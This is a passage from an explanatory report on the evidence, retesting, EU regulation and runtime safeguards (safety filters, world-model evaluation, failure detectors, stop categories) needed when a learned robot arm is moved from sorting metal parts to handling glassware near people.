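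A later version used depth images to move a Baxter, a two-armed research robot, into a target pose. It still worked in most tests with dim light, a person moving in the background, towels draped over the robot or a camera turned by about 10 degrees. Built-in structure may therefore help with some of the changes that repurposing brings, although reaching a pose is much simpler than unloading a rack.

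However, a predicted motion can be rigid and still be wrong. An SE3-Net could predict that a glass passes straight through a shelf, and the formula would allow it. The formula also doesn't suit a towel, a liquid or a glass that shatters, which don't move as a few rigid parts.

### Physics beneath the policy

Learned policies usually leave the details of joint motion to a conventional controller. VLPSA makes this division explicit. Ten times a second on the real arm, π0.5 outputs a chunk of 16 actions, which the system joins into a continuous path for the gripper. A controller that knows the arm's geometry then computes joint speeds 150 times a second. If V measures the squared distance from the path, the controller tries to satisfy

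dV/dt ≤ −γV + δ

with δ as small as possible. When δ is zero, V shrinks exponentially and the arm returns to the path. If an obstacle blocks the path, δ grows and the arm falls behind, but the barrier conditions stay in force.

This arrangement removes much of the delay that action chunks cause. VLPSA updates its map 40 times a second, so the controller can slow the arm in the middle of a chunk. The policy has no information about the correction until it receives its next image, and it may then keep outputting the blocked motion.

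The barrier proof assumes that the arm closely follows the commanded joint speeds. Wilkinson and colleagues found that contact can break this assumption in simulation, which explains some of VLPSA's remaining collisions. Filters that adjust only the gripper's motion, such as Agarwal and Raghunathan's, can only estimate where the forearm will go, because a seven-joint arm can move its elbow while holding its gripper still. VLPSA avoids this problem by commanding the joints directly.

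### Safety limits learned from images

All these filters rely on a formula for the distance to an obstacle. Spilling has no such convenient formula, so Nakamura and colleagues built a latent safety filter, which learns the limit from labelled images and uses a world model instead of written equations of motion.

The world model turns each camera image into a long list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts how z changes after an action. People label recorded images as failures or non-failures, for example according to whether anything has spilled. A network learns from these labels to give each z a safety margin ℓ(z), which is negative for failures. Solving the reachability equation approximately, with z in place of the physical state, then gives a value Q(z, a), which estimates the smallest margin the robot will have if it takes action a now and then acts as safely as possible.

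*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to use this value. The robot follows its normal policy until the estimated value falls below a threshold, then switches to a learned safety policy. Nakamura and colleagues tried this rule on a real arm that had to pick up an open bag of small sweets. They trained the arm's normal policy on both safe and unsafe demonstrations, then ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

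| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill but didn't increase the number of successful lifts. LatentCBF, the team's own method, changes the policy's action only as much as necessary. It considers thousands of candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds, rules out those that reduce the margin too quickly, and picks one close to the policy's action from the rest.

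This requires a margin that changes gradually. A network trained only to separate failures from non-failures gives nearly the same high value to every safe state, and the value drops sharply just before a spill, so the filter can't rank two safe-looking actions by risk. The team therefore trained ℓ to change smoothly between the two classes. They also trained Q on actions from a task policy, because a value learned only from very cautious behaviour is unreliable for the actions the filter has to evaluate.

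If sixty trials produce no spills, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that spills occur in at most 4.9% of such trials. Nakamura and colleagues say that their method cannot provide a formal guarantee because parts of it are learned. The method also assumes that failures are visible in the image. Sweets on a table are easy to see, but a hairline crack in a flask may not be. To use the filter for glassware, a team would need labelled recordings of glassware spilling and breaking.

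Changing one learned part can also stop another from working. In simulation, Tabbara and colleagues found that fine-tuning a pretrained image network for the safety filter substantially improved collision avoidance. But fine-tuning changes what the numbers in z represent, so the existing prediction network no longer works with them. An owner who updates the vision part for clear glass may then have to retrain the prediction network.

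### World models as test grounds

A world model can also replace some real trials with generated video. But most robot recordings show successes, so a model trained on them may not predict failures well. It might show a glass rising with the gripper after the fingers have missed it. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared existing models on successful and failed real runs and found them consistently less accurate on the failures.

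The team first trained its own model, HF-WM, on about 45,000 robot recordings and 83,000 recordings of people handling objects. In this stage, the model also had to predict how tracked points in the scene would move. This encourages physically sensible motion without requiring objects to move as rigid bodies, which Byravan's networks do require. In a second stage, the team altered the actions from successful runs, for example by closing the gripper too late. No real videos of the results existed, so HF-WM generated several for each altered sequence and was rewarded for the better ones.

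One part of the reward measured whether the robot in the video followed its commands. The other part came from a vision-language model that checked the video for physical errors, such as objects that passed through each other or floated without support. With only the physics reward, HF-WM tended to produce nearly motionless scenes, or plausible movements that contradicted the commands. A motionless scene passes most physical checks, so a high plausibility score doesn't show that a model correctly predicts the effects of an action. With both rewards, HF-WM's predictions improved slightly on every measure the team used. But the physics check relies on another learned model's judgement, and no equation prevents HF-WM from showing something impossible.

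The team then used HF-WM to estimate the success rates of six general-purpose robot policies and compared the estimates with the results of 90 real sessions per policy. HF-WM received the first image of each session and the policy's actions, and generated the rest of the session as video. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5 judged whether the robot in the video had succeeded. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983, and the predicted ranking of the policies was almost exactly right.

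This could save a developer many real trials when choosing between policies, but it doesn't show that the chosen policy is safe. Correlation measures only how closely the predicted and real success rates follow a straight line. If three policies succeed in 20%, 40% and 60% of real runs, and a model predicts 40%, 50% and 60%, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the prediction for the worst policy is 20 points too high. With only six policies, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.983 runs from about 0.85 to 0.998.

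A model can match a policy's overall success rate exactly and still be wrong about individual runs. Suppose a policy breaks a glass in three of 90 sessions, and the model shows breakages in three different sessions. The rates match, but the model has missed every real breakage. Ninety sessions are also too few to reliably detect rare harms, since a policy that injures someone once in 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of injuring no one in 90. Tu and colleagues measured task success, and a robot can complete its task even if it hits something on the way.

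The test also differed from everyday use because the model received a finished sequence of actions. If a policy had to react to generated images, an error in one image could change the policy's next action, and the errors could build up as they do on a real robot.

### Do written models hold a robot back?

One objection to using physics models is that a robot limited to what engineers can write down will never do the jobs that make learning attractive. Rus made a similar point at ICRA about folding laundry. Byravan notes that physics models capture general principles but often fit real data poorly, because the equations and the measured parameters are inexact. Filters can also make a robot fail more often, as VLPSA did in one group of tasks.

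A safety filter needs to model only the limit it enforces, not the whole task. VLPSA needs the arm's geometry and a map of the occupied space, but it needs no equations for picking up a banana because the learned policy, π0.5, handles that. Overall task success rose in the SafeLIBERO tests of both AEGIS and VLPSA because collisions had been spoiling many runs. When a limit is too hard to write down, as with spilling, a team can use a learned limit instead, but it then has no proof. Garg's hybrid position allows for both kinds, with written limits on speed and distance near people and a learned limit for a full flask.

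The reply works less well for tasks that consist mainly of contact. A filter can keep the arm away from every glass except the one it has to pick up. The filter's distance rule can't stop the fingers from crushing that one, so the glass's safety depends on the policy's grip and on any separate limit on the gripper's force.

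## What must be checked again when a robot changes jobs?

An arm that switches from handling metal parts to handling glassware keeps its motors, brakes and joint controller, so its owner can keep the evidence about them. Most of the other evidence depended on the fence, the objects the arm handled or the trained policy. The table assumes that the owner fits a new gripper and retrains the policy.

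| Evidence from the sorting job | What changes | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates of brakes and speed monitor | Nothing, if the hardware stays the same | Carry it over |
| Risk assessment | People, shards, liquid residues | Redo it for the new task |
| Fence with a gate switch | The fence is gone | Replace it with other protection |
| Speed limit | Load, exposed parts of the body, glass edges | Recalculate it, then measure the forces on site |
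| Stopping distance and clearance | Weight, gripper shape, moving people | Recalculate both |
| Camera position relative to the arm | Possibly a new bracket | Measure it again if anything moved |
| Perception error bound | Clear glass, new light, people in view | Measure it again on glass and on hands |
| 97% grasp success | Object, task, policy and scoring rule | Retest from zero |
| Response to instructions | New goals | Retest with several instructions for the same rack |
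| Threshold of any failure alarm | Policy and motions | Recalibrate it on the new job |

The force formula gives a different speed limit for each part of the body, and the robot must keep to the lowest one that applies. Suppose a rack holds 20 glasses and the arm travels 0.6 m to fetch each one and 0.6 m to put it down, or 24 m in all. This takes 18 seconds at the 1.36 m/s allowed for a blunt impact on a free hand, 65 seconds at the 0.37 m/s allowed for a glass rim, and just over three minutes at the 0.13 m/s allowed for a face. A clear screen that keeps faces away from the rack would save about two minutes per rack.

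The perception error bound needs separate values for hands and glasses. An error of 5 cm may be tolerable when the arm is half a metre from a hand, but it is too large for the gripper to enter a rack where the glasses stand 3 cm apart. To measure the error on glass, the owner must compare the estimated positions with true ones. One way to get a true position is to put a blackened copy of a vessel in a marked spot, measure it with the depth camera, and then replace it with the clear vessel. A one-in-a-thousand conformal limit would take at least 999 such measurements.

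The retest of task success should count broken glasses and emergency interventions separately from glasses left in the rack. As before, supporting a claim that at most 1% of racks end with a breakage requires 299 racks without one, all unloaded by the same policy.

### Risk assessment and performance levels

Under ISO 10218-2:2025, only a complete application counts as collaborative, so an assessment of the arm handling metal parts doesn't cover the same arm handling glassware. The owner has to list the new tasks, including clearing up broken glass and freeing a jammed rack, and ask how each could hurt someone.

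Where a control system reduces one of those risks, ISO 13849-1 grades its required reliability in five performance levels, each with an upper limit on the rate of dangerous failures. The last column shows how long a single robot would have to run without a dangerous failure to support the limit at 95% confidence.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures | Failure-free test |
|---|---|---|
| a | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 hours | 3.4 years |
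| b | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| c | Fewer than 3 in 1 million hours | 114 years |
| d | Fewer than 1 in 1 million hours | 342 years |
| e | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours | 3,420 years |

Engineers calculate these rates from component data instead of running the tests, and they account for the share of faults that self-tests detect. They must also control design and software errors, which component failure rates don't capture.

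The level a function needs depends on whether the injury could be serious and irreversible, whether people are often exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. In the standard's risk graph, a slight injury with frequent exposure and a good chance of avoidance requires level b. A serious injury under the same conditions requires level d, or level e if people have little chance to avoid it. A slow arm with padded fingers might only bruise someone, but a broken flask can sever a tendon, so a change of object can raise the required level even if the arm moves as before.

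### When the owner becomes the manufacturer

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (EUR-Lex, 2023), the EU's Machinery Regulation, sets out who is responsible for a modified machine. To count as a "substantial modification", a change must be made, physically or digitally, after the machine has been placed on the market or put into service, and the manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned it. The change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable and strong.

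Taking down the fence and connecting a laser scanner to the arm's safety controller probably meets all four conditions, unless the manufacturer planned for this use. Retraining the policy is a digital change, but on a literal reading it isn't a substantial modification if the existing protection is still sufficient. So an owner who retrains a policy every month inside a fenced cell would not take on new legal duties each time. The definition may also exclude some harmful changes, such as a retrained policy that drops more flasks near people, if the owner responds by lowering the speed setting rather than adding a guard or device.

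Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's obligations for it. They must carry out the conformity assessment and declare, on their sole responsibility, that the machine meets the requirements. If the risk assessment shows that the change affects only one machine in a larger installation, the obligations cover only that machine. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt. The Regulation also excludes machines specially designed for research and intended for temporary use in laboratories, but an ordinary arm permanently used to unload dishes is unlikely to qualify.

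The Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 (Certifico, *Regulation on machinery*, 2026). The EU has already amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, EUR-Lex), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus exempts machinery from the direct application of most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

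An owner who converts the arm in 2027 may therefore have to do so before the detailed AI requirements exist. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that no harmonised standards for AI were available under the Regulation in August 2026, but that the Regulation's general safety requirements apply in full. In the meantime, a manufacturer can rely on standards written for the AI Act, where they exist.

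### Can a vision model be a safety function?

EU law allows learned vision to perform a safety function in principle. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Its definition of a safety component includes software. EUROGIP gives a vision system that detects people as an example of AI that affects safety.

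Approval is stricter than for ordinary software. Part A of the Regulation's Annex I includes machine-learning systems with fully or partly self-evolving behaviour that ensure safety functions. A notified body, an outside organisation authorised to assess conformity, must take part in assessing machines and components in Part A. A high-risk category belongs there if, for example, the methods for assessing the risk of a new technology are still uncertain. Whether a network with frozen weights counts as self-evolving is debatable, so an owner should settle this with the notified body before buying the system.

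The Omnibus also clarifies when the AI Act treats a system as a safety component. A system used solely for purposes such as convenience, performance or quality control isn't one unless its failure would endanger people. A network that finds glasses might or might not be a safety component. Nobody is hurt if it misses a glass and leaves it in the rack, but it could injure someone if it misjudges the glass's position and the arm breaks the glass next to their hand. An independent limit on the arm's force helps the owner argue that vision errors don't endanger people, although shards would still be a hazard.

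It is harder to get enough evidence that a camera-based detector is reliable. Suppose people reach into the rack 20 times an hour and the detector misses one reach in 1,000. It would then miss 0.02 reaches an hour, or one every 50 hours. Not every miss leads to contact, but if the detector were the only protection and each miss counted as a dangerous failure, the rate would be 20,000 times the limit for level d. To meet the limit, the detector could miss at most one reach in 20 million, and demonstrating that by testing would take about 60 million reaches without a miss.

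A detector is easier to test than a whole policy because engineers can run it on recordings from many laboratories without moving a robot arm. But the 60 million reaches would have to be independent and representative of the gloves, sleeves, lighting and reflections in the owner's laboratory, so 60 million frames of the same few people would not be enough.

It is safer to let the vision model slow the arm but never raise its speed above what a conventional safety system allows. A certified laser scanner, or a fixed cap on force and speed, then provides the protection that needs a performance level. The camera can slow the arm earlier, when someone turns towards the rack. If the network misses that person, the arm runs at the speed the conventional system allows. This reduces contacts between the arm and people, and the owner doesn't have to prove how rarely the network fails.

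If the arm may exceed its speed cap whenever the camera detects nobody, a person the network misses could be hit at a speed above the cap. The network then needs the evidence of reliability that the cap had made unnecessary. An owner may still be tempted to allow this, because a cap low enough for contact with a face makes the job so slow.

### Safety supplied by the workplace

A barrier offers protection that doesn't depend on the policy. BMW says it added safety barriers and partitions when it tried out Figure 02, a humanoid robot, at its Spartanburg plant in South Carolina in 2025. Market Business News reports that, by BMW's account, the robot positioned more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 operating hours over ten months.

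The robot handled about 72 parts an hour, which is good evidence that a humanoid can do repetitive factory work for months, but weak evidence that it is safe near people. Even if there was no dangerous failure in the whole pilot, 1,250 hours are only enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that such failures happen less than about once every 420 hours. To meet the limit for level d, the robot would have to run about 2,400 times as long without one.

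The barriers compensate for that missing evidence by keeping people out of the robot's reach. They would protect people equally well if Figure replaced the robot's policy, as long as the new policy couldn't make the robot reach over the barriers or throw a part. BMW's experience therefore applies best to another job with similar parts behind similar barriers. It provides little evidence about unloading glassware beside people, where the same robot would need force limits, a way to keep its distance, or both.

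The laboratory's owner could borrow part of the idea by using a cabinet with two doors. Staff could put a washed rack in on one side while the arm works on the other, and switches could stop the arm whenever both doors are open. The arm would still occasionally break a flask, but inside the cabinet. The owner would then mainly have to show that the switches work and that staff can clear up shards safely.

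### Fewer trials for a new job

Retesting takes time because performance depends on combinations of conditions. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, studied how to choose the most informative combinations to test. They fine-tuned π0 on a UR5e for three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They varied the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid and used three table heights and three external camera positions. After excluding positions that the arm couldn't reach or where objects would overlap, they tested all 2,331 remaining combinations, at about a minute each.

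The method begins with 30 randomly chosen trials. A statistical model uses the results to predict the robot's score in every untested combination and to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The method then chooses the next trial based on how much its result should improve the predictions, updates the model with that result, and repeats. Scores give credit for partial progress, such as touching a block without lifting it, so even a failed trial provides some information.

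With a budget of 100 trials, the method usually reached the accuracy of random testing in 20 to 40 fewer trials. The team estimated this by drawing results from the complete set it had already collected, so it didn't measure the saving in a live test. It also assumed that the policy would do the same thing each time in the same conditions. The saving is 20 to 40 minutes of robot time with one-minute trials, and would be 80 to 160 minutes with four-minute racks. It would matter more if each trial put expensive glassware at risk.

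The owner can use the map to find weak spots, such as a corner of the rack where the arm often misses. Liao and colleagues found that scores depended most on the object's position, slightly less on the camera and least on the table's height. They point out that this ranking depends on how much each factor was changed, which was about 15 cm for the object, 75 cm for the camera and 2.5 cm for the table. They didn't vary the material, lighting or starting pose. An owner could add the type of glass as another factor, but predictions for thin flasks would require trials with thin flasks or with objects that behave like them.

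The selected trials can't also serve as the 299 trials for a claim about breakages. That calculation needs a random sample of the racks the robot will encounter, but the method chooses unusual conditions where its predictions are uncertain. It makes sense to search for weaknesses first, correct them, freeze the policy and then test it on randomly chosen racks.

Fixing one weakness can create another. In a further experiment, the team collected extra demonstrations for selected conditions, and the robot's scores fell in some of those conditions. After retraining, the owner should retest both the conditions the new demonstrations were meant to fix and those that worked before.

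### Alarms while the robot works

Tests before the robot starts work can't cover every rack, so researchers also try to detect failures as they develop. Agia distinguishes two kinds of failure. The robot may behave erratically, for example when its arm keeps changing direction above a glass, and this shows up as inconsistent actions. It may also fail to make progress, for example when its arm moves smoothly towards the wrong shelf, and a vision-language model can look for this in the camera images.

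Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, look for signs of failure in the actions alone. A policy that outputs chunks of actions usually plans further ahead than the robot executes before the next chunk, so two consecutive chunks overlap. ActProbe compares the two plans for the same moments:

inconsistency = average of (old planned action − new planned action)²

If the old plan moves the gripper 10 mm to the left and the new one moves it 10 mm to the right, the inconsistency is high. ActProbe also measures the overall size of the commands, because large corrections often precede a failure. A small network combines the two measurements over time, taking the task into account, and outputs a probability of failure for each new chunk. ActProbe needs no camera images or access to the policy's internals, and each check takes about 3 milliseconds.

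The team set the alarm threshold with conformal calibration on successful simulated runs, so that at most 15% of successful runs should trigger a false alarm. In simulation, the detector did reasonably well even in the first quarter of a run. Given one run that would fail and one that would succeed, it scored the failing one higher about 76% of the time on average.

The team then moved the policy and the detector from simulation to a real Unitree G1-D humanoid, without retraining or changing the threshold. The robot had to pick up a yellow pear in 12 trials and a milk carton in another 12. The team recorded the runs and applied the detector afterwards, so the alarms never stopped the robot. A verdict counted as correct if the detector raised an alarm in a failed run or none in a successful one.

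| Detector | Pear | Carton | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| SAFE-MLP, which reads the policy's internal signals | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| STAC-Single, which compares overlapping plans only | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 24 (4%) |

ActProbe beat the other detectors, as Huang and colleagues stress, but its accuracy was 46% (95% confidence interval 26% to 67%), and a coin toss would be right half the time. That figure also combines missed failures with false alarms, which an owner would need to know separately. If nearly all the robot's attempts failed, for instance, an alarm in half of them would be more useful than the 46% suggests.

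The transfer breaks the assumption behind the threshold, that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. The calibration runs used a simulated Franka arm, while the new runs used a humanoid with a different body and real cameras, handling objects absent from the simulated training. Suppose 15% of successful simulated runs score above a threshold of 0.8 and another 25% score between 0.7 and 0.8. If the real robot's motions raise every score by 0.1, the false-alarm rate rises from 15% to 40%. If they lower the scores, there are fewer false alarms but more missed failures. STAC-Single was wrong in 23 of 24 trials, which suggests that its threshold was far from the right value for the new robot.

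The owner can restore the assumption by calibrating the detector on the real arm in its new job. This takes at least 6 successful runs for a 15% false-alarm rate and at least 99 for a 1% rate, and runs from the final retest could be used. Even then, the guarantee limits only false alarms, not missed failures, so the alarm can't replace a safety function. At a 15% rate, the alarm would also call someone over unnecessarily for about one successful rack in seven, and staff may soon stop taking it seriously.

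### What the arm should do next

An alarm helps only if the robot has a safe way to respond. For a stationary arm with an empty gripper, the safe response is usually to stop. The electrical standard for machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, so the motors can hold the arm in position.

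With glassware, the choice of stop matters because a category 0 stop may drop a flask if the gripper needs power to hold it, and hard braking can spill a full one. A walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. If the arm has trapped someone's hand against the rack, locking the brakes keeps the hand trapped. The arm should then back away a few centimetres or let the person push it aside, because releasing its joints could bring down the arm and its load.

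The response should therefore depend on what the arm is doing. Conventional code should choose it, because the policy has just become unreliable. If the gripper is empty, the arm can stop. If it holds a glass and nobody is touching the arm, it can slow down, keep its grip, hold the glass upright and put it in a padded tray reserved for this purpose. If the fingers may have slipped, staying still over the rack and calling for help may be better than carrying the glass past people. The force limit and the distance filter must stay active throughout, since someone may have stepped into a path that was clear a moment earlier.

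Some failures happen too quickly for an ActProbe alarm to help, because ActProbe updates its estimate only when the policy outputs a new chunk. If a chunk lasts a second, an arm moving at 0.37 m/s travels 37 cm before the next check, and a glass that slips from the gripper at a height of one metre hits the floor in less than half a second. The alarm is more useful for failures that develop gradually, such as repeated attempts to grip the same flask.

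Conventional code should return the arm to its standard starting pose before the policy takes over again. The sorting job never required a fallback, so the owner has to test the whole fallback, including the restart, with full, wet and cracked vessels.
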